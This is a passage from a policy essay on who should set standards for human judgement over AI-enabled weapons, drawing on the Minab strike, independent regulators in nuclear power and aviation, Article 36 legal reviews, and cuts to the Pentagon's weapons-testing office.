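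Later accounts blame AI more. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg it had found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The inquiry reportedly also cited cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). These officials probably knew more than Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, before the general had submitted any findings.

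The two versions are partly compatible. People failed to correct the record, and haste and trust in the software may explain why nobody caught the error before launch. The published evidence does not show how much each factor contributed, and the Pentagon controls the documents that could show this.

### An illustration: how long to review a target

The conflict of interest can be put in numbers. The following model is an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose that software proposes targets and an operator checks each one before approving a strike. A standard-setter has to choose the review time *t*, in seconds, that makes this total cost as small as possible:

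w·a·exp(−t/τ) + c·t

- *a* is the expected civilian harm per target if the operator approves at once.
- *τ* (tau) measures how quickly review catches mistakes. After τ seconds, 37% of the expected harm remains, and after another τ seconds, 37% of that.
- *w* is the weight that the setter gives to civilian harm.
- *c* is the cost of each second of delay, for example because the target escapes or fires first.

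One more second of review adds a loss of c and prevents harm worth (w·a/τ)·exp(−t/τ). These are equal at the best review time, t = τ·ln(w·a/(c·τ)). If w·a is no larger than c·τ, the best time is zero. This could describe a ship under missile attack, where the loss from each second of review is very large and few civilians are near the target.

Now let τ be 30 seconds, and let w·a be eight times c·τ when the setter gives both costs their full weight.

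| Setter | Best review time | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both costs full weight | 62 seconds | 1/8 |
| Gives civilian harm half weight | 42 seconds | 1/4 |
| Gives delay half weight | 83 seconds | 1/16 |

Halving w shortens the review by τ·ln 2, or about 21 seconds, and doubles the harm that remains. A deploying force might halve w by caring half as much about civilians as about its own losses. An outside body that loses nothing from delay might halve c, which lengthens the review by the same 21 seconds.

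The review that is too short is the worse error, however. When both kinds of loss are counted in full, it adds a loss equivalent to about nine seconds of delay per target, while the review that is too long adds about six. This is a modest reason to prefer a cautious setter. The advantage disappears if the outside body's bias is much stronger than the force's, and a setter who ignored delay completely would never let the operator stop checking.

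The model also assumes that checking works. At Minab, an operator who spent another minute comparing the target with the same outdated record would have learned nothing. A standard that only sets how many seconds an operator must spend checking would not address this kind of failure, so someone also has to make sure the operator has current information.

### Arguments for leaving the decision with the force

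Armies have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle wastes ammunition and may kill friendly troops, and soldiers stop using equipment they don't trust. Ukrainian drone companies told Air Force Times they leave the final decision to strike to a person because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is too high. One interviewee said automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. Ukraine is fighting for survival, so this is good evidence that self-interest can keep a human in charge without an outside regulator.

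But the companies' reason will weaken as the software improves. The same article quotes Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%, but figures that old are a poor guide to current systems. An army's interest in reliability also covers only some failures. The missile at Minab seems to have gone where commanders sent it. An army has a strong reason to fix a missile that misses, but less reason to spend time checking whether an old target is now a school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

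Expertise is a stronger argument against separation. Officers know how fast an enemy launcher can move, what an operator can see on a screen and what happens to a unit that waits too long. Much of this knowledge is secret. An outsider who did not understand air defence might require a human decision on every incoming missile and get a ship's crew killed. In the model, the force is the best source for τ and c.

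The weight on civilian harm, w, is a judgement about whose lives to put at risk and for what gain, and an officer's technical knowledge doesn't settle it. The force also controls the technical facts, and by claiming twice the true cost of delay it can shorten the review by the same 21 seconds as by halving w. An outside standard-setter would therefore need its own access to test data and operational records. Military leaders also may not use the expertise they have. An analyst had noticed the problem at Minab years earlier, and no one ever asked the agency that normally does the full assessment to do one.

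Another objection is that commanders answer for the results of an attack, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a weapon under rules that somebody else wrote. Divided authority could also let everyone escape blame, because the commander could claim to have followed the rule and the rule-maker could reply that it never ordered the strike. This is a serious objection to letting an outside body approve individual attacks. It is a weaker objection to outside rules, because commanders already fight under laws and rules of engagement that they did not write, and they remain responsible for their decisions.

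The argument also depends on commanders actually having to answer for results. Nine months after Minab, the public had no official account of who had decided what. If a commander's own organisation controls the evidence and the date of publication, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has answered for anything. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. So the argument from responsibility supports letting commanders conduct attacks and having someone else investigate.

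Defenders of the present system can also point out that it already separates soldiers from policy. Civilians draft and sign Directive 3000.09, and they serve a president whom voters can remove. An independent commission of experts might be further from the military but also further from the voters, and decisions about how a country fights arguably belong to its elected government. This may be the best argument against letting such a commission set the standard.

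However, civilian control mainly guards against armed forces that disobey the government, and it offers little protection when the government itself wants fewer limits. Hegseth, a civilian, has called for "maximum lethality" and complained about "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replied in the same article that a sole focus on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. Civilian leaders also have political interests that officers lack. If the reports are right, Hegseth's advisers timed the release of the Minab findings around the midterms. The need for democratic authority is a reason to involve the legislature, which voters also elect, and it does not require one department to do all five jobs.

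The last argument is that a country that binds itself to careful review may lose to an enemy that doesn't, and more of its soldiers may die. Seapower Magazine reported that when the Pentagon announced its portfolio manager, its chief spokesman said adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems each year. In the model, a faster enemy raises c and shortens the best review time.

The enemy's speed is a reason for a looser standard in some situations, whoever sets it. An outside body could take that speed into account too, though it might react more slowly, which matters most for exceptions in wartime. Testing and investigation are different, because an enemy gains little if an independent engineer measures how often a drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher, provided the results stay secret where necessary. Most duties under humanitarian law apply whether or not the enemy obeys them.

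Coyle also rejects the idea that restraint must wait until every rival agrees. She told Common Dreams that groups of states had created norms against landmines and cluster munitions despite objections from major powers, which eventually abided by them. Her examples show that norms can spread without unanimous support, but these norms are also fragile. In 2025, several European states that border Russia decided to leave the mine treaty. Military powers can also veto an international standard at the CCW.

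### Regulatory capture

Moving standard-setting outside the Pentagon would not guarantee independent decisions. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the organisation it regulates, can happen without bribery. A body that oversees autonomous weapons would depend on the military for data and security clearances. It would hire former officers, because few other people understand the weapons, and some of its staff would hope for later jobs with the military or its suppliers. Staff would meet programme managers every week but probably never speak to people who live where the drones fly.

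The term "capture" doesn't quite fit the present American arrangement, since the Pentagon's reviewers have always belonged to the organisation they review. A captured outside body could be worse in one respect. It might accept the military's estimate of the harm caused by delay and arrive at the same 42-second review, and the public would trust the result more because the body was supposedly independent.

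An outside body could also become too cautious. Newspapers would blame it if a drone hit a school, but hardly anyone would notice if a soldier died because a drone arrived a year late, so its staff would have good reason to keep asking for more tests. Nuclear and aviation regulation offer examples of regulators becoming too cautious and of regulators becoming too lenient. Decision deadlines and a legal duty to consider the harm caused by delay would reduce the risk of excessive caution, but would also give the force more opportunities to press for approval.

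The risk of capture also depends on the overseer's job. An office that approves weapons works with the same programme managers for years and needs their cooperation on the next drone. If a legislature appoints investigators to examine a single strike, and they disband after publishing their findings, they have less time to become dependent on the military and less to lose by offending it.

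## What separating regulator from operator did in nuclear work and aviation

In nuclear work and aviation, governments have tried to take safety decisions away from the organisations that gain from lax ones. Four cases are well documented publicly: American civil nuclear power, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, a British surveillance aircraft lost over Afghanistan, and the American sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The British aircraft and the weapons sites are the closest parallels to autonomous weapons, because in both cases the operator is a defence organisation that has to keep secrets.

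### The Atomic Energy Commission and Three Mile Island

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to use nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC put weapons and promotion first, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. In the 1960s critics called the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's history page, even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation, and Congress abolished the AEC.

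*Atomic Fission*, an official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), dates the start of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulating civilian plants. A research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over nuclear weapons work and the promotion of nuclear energy. According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, the NRC's authority did not extend to defence facilities.

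On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators did not recognise the leak for more than two hours, and part of the core melted, although little radiation got out. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety.

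By then the NRC had been separate for four years, and it no longer had a legal duty to promote nuclear power. One of its own commissioners still thought it "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry", and the inquiry found it so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected overall safety.

The NRC also knew less about the plants than it could have. Its inspectors relied heavily on the companies' records. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for the damaged reactor had finished an inspection by reading files and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Companies reported their own incidents, and a frank report could lead to expensive new rules for them.

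In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the flow of emergency cooling water, a mistake that operators at Three Mile Island later repeated. The incident could have served as a warning, but an NRC publication listed it as a valve malfunction and did not mention what the operators had done. An inspector who saw the danger spent five months trying to get his own office to act, then went directly to two commissioners. They thought the matter serious enough to explore further, but he met them only a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

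The NRC's classification of equipment also caused problems. Its reviewers concentrated on components labelled "safety-related", and the company proposed the labels. The valve that stuck open was not labelled because a second valve behind it could close the pipe, and the second was not labelled because the first was there. The Pentagon's exemptions from senior review carry a similar risk, because the services are responsible for submitting the weapons that need review.

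Timing weakened the review as well. The NRC did its full safety review only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, when officials were reluctant to order major changes. The Pentagon's reviewers see a weapon before formal development, which should help, but at the fielding stage they face the same pressure to avoid major changes.

None of this makes the split a mistake. The company had permission to build the reactor before the NRC existed, and four years is a short time to change an agency's habits. Much of what the inquiry found was disorganisation, and even a regulator entirely independent of the industry can lose an inspector's warning.

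The NRC has since lost part of its formal independence. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling extends to the NRC and similar agencies, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026). President Trump had already fired one NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson. A White House spokeswoman defended the dismissal, saying that organisations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (NPR, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

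*The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), by legal scholars in The Regulatory Review, argues that a nuclear accident is now more likely unless the courts, insurers, Congress and the industry make up for the NRC's lost independence. The argument is based on incentives and includes no measurements, though the NRC is certainly changing fast. It is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under an executive order, according to a September letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Shortly before the ruling, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy and said that soaring demand for power required quicker licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

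### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated the 737 MAX, was formally separate from Boeing, which built it. But under a programme that Congress had mandated, the FAA delegated some certification work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explained. Boeing employees therefore checked parts of a Boeing design for the government while the company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus.

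In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Before both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

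Majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated and published a 239-page report in September 2020. Fortune (2020) lists the five causes they gave:

- pressure to update the 737 quickly and cheaply;
- faulty assumptions about the design and about how pilots would perform;
- a "culture of concealment" at Boeing;
- the conflict of interest in deputising Boeing's employees;
- Boeing's influence over senior FAA managers.

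The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). This finding came from one party's staff, whose account was harsher than the more technical inquiries before it. If it is right, hiring more engineers would not have been enough, because the FAA already had people who understood the problems and their managers sided with the manufacturer.

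Regulators have a good reason to delegate, because the people designing a new aircraft know the most about it. A regulator that refused their help would need a far larger staff and would still learn about the design second-hand. But a regulator that delegates risks depending on the company both for the facts and for the judgement about what they mean.

The MAX had met the FAA's requirements. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters. The FAA grounded the aircraft for about twenty months. Delegation continued, but a law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the company employees who do delegated work and penalises supervisors who interfere with them.

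### The Nimrod and the Military Aviation Authority

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, exploded in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing 14 servicemen. Enemy fire did not cause the explosion. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out how the Ministry of Defence had satisfied itself since 1979 that the aircraft was safe to fly. His terms of reference, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reprints, singled out a 2005 "safety case", a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

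The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the safety case, QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and the ministry's project team accepted the result. All three missed the hazard. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe anyway. An independent adviser who shares that assumption adds very little scrutiny. Haddon-Cave also condemned the ministry's "leadership, culture and priorities", as FlightGlobal reported.

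Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations. The ministry agreed to create an airworthiness authority under a three-star officer and a joint body to investigate military air accidents. It also agreed to change its approach to safety cases and introduce a new system of "duty holders", named people who answer personally for safety.

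The Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010. Haddon-Cave had proposed that a single regulator, reporting to a senior civil servant, oversee airworthiness across all three services and the ministry's equipment organisation. The minister agreed in principle but adjusted the arrangement for clearing aircraft for service, according to the MAA external audit panel. The authority is separate from the squadrons that fly the aircraft, but it is part of the same ministry.

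Haddon-Cave also recommended an audit by outsiders, which is unusual for a military regulator. *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014* (2015) records that auditors came in 2012 and returned for two weeks in November 2014. They assessed whether the authority had carried out his recommendations and, later, their own. Such audits help check that a reform has been carried out, but they do not establish that fewer aircraft crash.

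### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside overseer for the American nuclear weapons sites, which it had excluded from the NRC's authority in 1974. The Department of Energy owns these sites, writes their safety rules and has contractors run them. The board reviews the rules and how the sites apply them. It has seats for five civilian experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one political party, according to its *DNFSB Board*. It cannot fine anyone or stop work. It makes recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but may reject.

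This arrangement can work while the department cooperates, and the board says it did for most of three decades. In October 2025 the board reported on an investigation that began with workers' allegations about parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and dismantling. It identified 19 possible improvements. But when the department rejected an earlier recommendation about tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina, the board could only ask for annual progress reports. In July 2026 it was still waiting for the report due that April.

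The board's oversight depends heavily on access, and the law requires the department to provide "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board "considers necessary". In 2018 the department issued an order giving itself the power to decide what was necessary. Congress tightened the law in response, and its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later criticised the order as an inappropriate attempt to control the board's access. In 2022 the department and the board signed an agreement on how to work together.

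On 10 March 2026 two senior department officials returned to much of the 2018 position in a memo, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reproduced in a letter of protest to the energy secretary. The officials told site managers to withhold drafts of new safety standards. If a manager thought a request might exceed the board's authority, the manager was to provide nothing until headquarters had reviewed it.

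The board has the better legal argument, but it still does not have the documents. Congress excluded "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons" from the board's work, but the same provision entitles the board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its other functions. The 2020 amendment explicitly covers deliberative documents and forbids the board to publish them. The department's position has some substance because of that exclusion, because Congress made the board an adviser, and because the department is responsible if something goes wrong.

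In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the worst in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, some for meetings and reports that the board's staff had long received. The board could not complete a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be very dangerous. Officials had paused their cooperation to consider whether the board had jurisdiction over the review. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute over the Nevada site was still going on.

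The board also lost its quorum in January 2025, for the second time in two years, when its membership fell to two, the GAO found. That October, one of the two finished his term, leaving only Patricia Lee, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). The Spokesman-Review, citing the GAO, warned that after a year without a quorum the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. Some department officials have since given the missing quorum as a reason for not answering the board's requests. The board disputes this, but a president can still weaken an overseer by leaving seats empty, without dismissing anyone.

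The board's problems have not come from a lack of money. Congress gave it $42 million for 2026, and the White House asked for $45 million for 2027, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The same article reports that the board stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive material. The board had itself recently lost several regular sources of information.

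In August 2026 the department revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four more, which it described as a move from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted in November, senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the changes, including whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new wording.

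### How the four bodies compare

The table applies the five parts of independence to each body at the time when its independence mattered most.

| | NRC, 1979 | FAA, 737 MAX | Military Aviation Authority, from 2010 | Safety Board, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | President and Senate | President and Senate; Boeing supplied the deputised employees | Ministry appoints a three-star officer | President and Senate; four of five seats are empty |
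| **Budget** | Congress | Congress; Boeing paid the deputised employees | Ministry | Congress |
| **Access** | Wide legal powers, but inspectors relied on company records | Depended heavily on what Boeing disclosed | Works inside the ministry | Wide legal right, which the department disputes |
| **Power to block** | Could refuse a licence | Could refuse certification | Regulates all three services | None |
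| **Right to publish** | Yes | Yes, except commercial secrets | Ministry published the outside audit | Yes, except protected information; routine reports suspended |

The NRC and the FAA both had the power to stop an operator, but neither used it in time. At the NRC, the people who could refuse a licence did not have the warnings that their own inspectors had. At the FAA, managers had expert advice and overruled it. The Safety Board has expert staff but no power to stop anything, and its staff now get less and less information. Formal separation is therefore not enough. A regulator also needs its own access to the facts, its own experts, and managers who will back those experts against the operator.

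Separation may still be necessary. Before 1975 one US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and before 2010 the British forces largely regulated their own aircraft. Congress and Haddon-Cave looked closely at the results, and both wanted a separate regulator. Neither could show that separation would be enough, and Haddon-Cave also wanted changes to leadership and personal responsibility.

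The table also suggests that budgets matter less than one might expect, at least when they are adequate. The Safety Board's funding remained steady during the worst access dispute in its history.

The *Slaughter* ruling makes it harder for the United States to combine all five parts. According to The Regulatory Review's interpretation, Congress can now protect an agency's members from dismissal at will only if the agency exercises no executive power, with an exception for the central bank. A commission that could keep a weapon out of service would probably not meet that test. Congress may have to choose between reviewers who can block a weapon but can be dismissed at will and reviewers with secure posts who can only advise.

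### Why the effect is hard to measure

These inquiries explain particular disasters, and none of them estimates how much safer an industry becomes when its regulator is separate from its operators. Inquiries follow accidents, so they examine regulators that failed and seldom those that prevented accidents. The figures in the record mostly measure activity, such as recommendations accepted, requests refused and directives revised.

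Comparing accidents before and after a reform would not help much either, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry has one every ten years on average and that separation halves the rate. If accidents occur independently, the chance of no accident in ten years is e^(−1), or 37%, without the reform and e^(−0.5), or 61%, with it. Ten accident-free years are therefore only about 1.65 times as likely if the reform works as if it does nothing. After *t* accident-free years the ratio is exp(0.05·t), which takes about 60 years to reach 20. Other things would change in the meantime. After Three Mile Island, for example, the American industry also improved operator training and control rooms, so later safety cannot be attributed to the 1974 split alone.

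Researchers could learn faster from near misses, as long as everyone keeps recording them in the same way. Some senators fear that the Department of Energy's new directives eliminate standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If they do, it will be harder to tell whether weaker oversight has made the sites more dangerous.

Weapons offer a better opportunity to measure what outside testing adds, because engineers can repeat a trial many times. Without waiting for fatal accidents, a government could give the same drone to the Army's testers and to an outside team and compare the faults each found.

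### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The FAA's dependence on Boeing is the most direct warning, because the engineers who understand a drone's targeting software work for the company that wrote it or the military force that wants it. An outside reviewer would have to borrow some of these engineers, and should at least have enough experts of its own to notice when a borrowed one is wrong. A reviewer that read the Army's test reports but never watched a drone fly would repeat the NRC's mistake at Three Mile Island.

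The Safety Board's experience suggests that the law needs a quick way to settle disputes over access, because a right of access is worth little if the force can decide which requests it covers. The law also has to provide for empty seats. The board's staff still have some delegated powers, and a weapons reviewer's staff might need more so that a vacancy does not stop its work.

However, an outside standard for human judgement would go further into military decisions than any of these bodies does. The Safety Board oversees the assembly and dismantling of nuclear weapons but has no say over their design. The Military Aviation Authority decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly and leaves the choice of targets to others. Commanders have a reason to want the Authority's rules to work, because those rules protect their own crews, whereas a limit on how large an area a drone may search would mainly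 protect people outside the force.

Aviation regulators also agree on what counts as a failure. Nobody disputes that a crash is one, and it leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a list of the dead. A strike that kills civilians may be an error, a crime or a lawful attack whose expected harm was proportionate, and the two sides will usually disagree about which. The enemy may control the site where the evidence lies, while the attacking force holds any software logs the drone sent back before it exploded.

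An enemy also adapts to avoid detection, unlike a mechanical fault such as a leaking fuel pipe. Once the crews of rocket launchers learn what a drone looks for, they can disguise a launcher as a lorry, or park among lorries so that the drone attacks the wrong vehicle. The error rate that a reviewer approved in spring may be badly out of date by summer. Aircraft certificates also go out of date, but more slowly. A weapons regulator would need steady access to operational data, the kind of access that the Department of Energy has been withdrawing from the Safety Board.

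Grounding a weapon is also harder than grounding an airliner. Airlines could fly other aircraft for the twenty months that the MAX was out of service. An army under attack may have no other weapon for the job, so a reviewer who could only approve or ban it would be under great pressure to approve. The power to impose narrower limits, such as a smaller search area until engineers fix a fault, would be easier to use in wartime.

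## Independent review inside government

Many governments already have weapons reviewers who work outside the unit that wants the weapon. Lawyers check whether the armed forces could use it legally, and testers check whether it works. A few defence ministries also consult ethics advisers. These reviewers have security clearances and know the armed forces well, so strengthening an existing review body would be easier than creating an international inspectorate.

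### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Under the treaty text reprinted by the ICRC, the state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The article does not specify who should carry out this review or how.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sets out the usual steps. Reviewers first establish whether the item is a new weapon, means or method. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts that kind of weapon, such as the ban on chemical weapons. If they find none, they apply the general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse.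 They can then approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions.

Reviewers get their evidence mainly from the manufacturer and the armed forces. German reviewers, for example, receive a full technical description of the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks, along with medical and environmental assessments (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017, *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*). The British ministry and the Belgian review commission can also run their own tests.

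Autonomy makes this evidence harder to collect and interpret. SIPRI (2015), a Stockholm peace research institute, warned that reviewers would need complex and expensive tests of performance and of the risk of losing control. Buchan adds that a neural network may pass its trials for reasons its developers can't explain, and may then behave differently in places its training data didn't cover. If the network keeps learning in service, the system in use will differ from the one the lawyers reviewed.

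States also disagree about what needs a legal review. Buchan argues that software that proposes targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, is a means of warfare and needs a review even if people make the final decision. The United States requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, though its lawyers may advise on other things. Target-ranking software could therefore be exempt from both compulsory legal review and the senior review.

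In Buchan's view, a modified weapon counts as new only if the change is material. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. If the Army retrained the rocket-launcher drone to see through camouflage, a lawyer would certainly review it again under Australia's approach, but under Buchan's, someone would first have to decide that the retraining was material.

### Who does the reviews

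The United States is not a party to the protocol but has required legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. It has no central review body, so lawyers in the Army, Navy and Air Force departments review the weapons their own departments want to buy. The Pentagon may not acquire a weapon until it has met the legal requirements, so an unfavourable opinion carries weight. But a lawyer acting alone generally cannot attach conditions to a weapon's use, and the records are classified. In Britain, military lawyers from the three services work together at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, where another lawyer checks each opinion.

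Sweden has kept its reviewers further from the armed forces. The Government of Sweden's *Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects* describes a body that checks any Swedish agency's studies, purchases and modifications of weapons. The government chooses its members, who include lawyers, doctors, military officers and weapons engineers, but the delegation is formally independent of the government. By law, the agencies must report all their weapon projects to it. In 2017 it was carrying out two or three reviews a year. It reports to the government annually, and anyone can request its unclassified documents.

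The delegation's decisions do not bind the agencies, which can appeal to the government. The delegation relies on test results that the agencies supply, although it can ask for more. Its engineers come from the defence research agency and from the agency that buys the weapons. They make the delegation more likely to notice a technical problem than lawyers working alone, but they may share the buyer's assumptions, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod did.

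The Dutch system is closer to the armed forces but can have more effect. A commission inside the defence ministry advises the minister, whose decision binds all the forces. By 2017 it had approved very few weapons without conditions, and it could require a new review after a set period. It also warned applicants early when it expected to refuse, so they could withdraw or propose something else. These details come from the ministries' answers to a questionnaire, so they may be flattering. Still, they suggest that a reviewer whose advice usually becomes an order can do more than a more independent reviewer whose advice the forces may ignore.

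Few countries are known to conduct weapons reviews at all. The protocol has 174 parties, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries conduct reviews. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, found at least 20, including the United States and Israel, which are not parties, so only about one party in ten is known to conduct them. The evidence for some of the 20 is thin. Thirteen had confirmed their procedures to the ICRC or were covered in her interviews with officials, but the other seven had mostly told diplomatic meetings that they complied.

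Secrecy makes it hard to judge the quality of the reviews that do take place. Australia has tried to help by convening three meetings for government experts to describe their methods to one another. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a summary of the March 2025 Geneva meeting, this sharing is voluntary.

### Lawful use and sufficient judgement

Suppose American lawyers review the drone that searches for rocket launchers after it loses its video link. They would normally consider whether it is designed to cause needless injury, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited class. If trials show that it usually distinguishes launchers from lorries, it will probably pass. It could pass with a search area of ten square kilometres or a hundred, because a commander could use either version lawfully somewhere.

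Commanders decide whether a particular attack is lawful, because that depends on the facts at the time. Buchan points out that Article 36 does not require an ethical or policy review. At the Pentagon, the senior review is a separate policy check.

Legal reviewers can still affect human control by setting conditions on a weapon's use. Buchan imagines a robotic vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that reliably tells combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that reflects these results. If engineers cannot show that a weapon is predictable and secure, Buchan would have reviewers restrict it to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its deployment.

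On this reasoning, human control compensates for an unreliable machine, and the case for it weakens as the machine improves. People who believe a human should make the decision to kill even when software makes fewer mistakes need another argument. Some lawyers find one in the Martens Clause, which protects people under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent. If the clause were a rule in its own right, reviewers might have to reject a weapon that kills people without close human control. Buchan thinks state practice does not support that reading and the clause only helps to interpret other rules. A state can still choose to go further. Norway, for instance, lets its reviewers take ethical concerns into account.

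Some governments doubt that national reviews can deal with autonomous weapons at all, and Jevglevskaja names China and Brazil among them. Some delegations at a 2016 meeting in Geneva saw limited value in reviews without common international standards. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) also questioned whether better national reviews were the right priority.

Common standards would make legal review much more useful. Reviewers must apply all the international law that binds their state, and American reviewers apply domestic law too. If a treaty or statute set a maximum search area, lawyers could reject a drone that exceeded it. The Geneva draft has a clause on legal reviews but would not yet let them do so.

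### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, according to a critical letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The armed services run most trials through their own test agencies, but the director approves the test plans for programmes on an oversight list and gives Congress a separate opinion of the results.

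On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons.

Sources disagree about how large the office was before the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the total at 94 people. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, while the lawmakers' letter cites the same audit for a figure of 126. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian positions. The land warfare group, which would probably oversee an Army drone, had dropped from 19 positions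 to 4 and then risen to 5.

The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Even with the shorter list, each civilian position had nearly four programmes to cover in January 2026, up from about three before the cuts. The order also ended the office's support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told GAO that they had no access to the central database for about two months and that some of them now covered fields outside their expertise.

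Oversight of drones is particularly weak when they are bought through fast-track routes. By February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. GAO was concerned that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests. A drone could be on sale to the Army, in trials and close to deployment without the director's staff ever examining it.

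Supporters of the cuts can argue that late tests delay weapons that soldiers need. Former defence officials agreed that a smaller office might speed up fielding but feared the loss of independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. In December 2025, GAO instead recommended saving time by involving testers earlier. Engineers could then fix faults while changes are still cheap, but this requires testers who are free to join a programme at the start.

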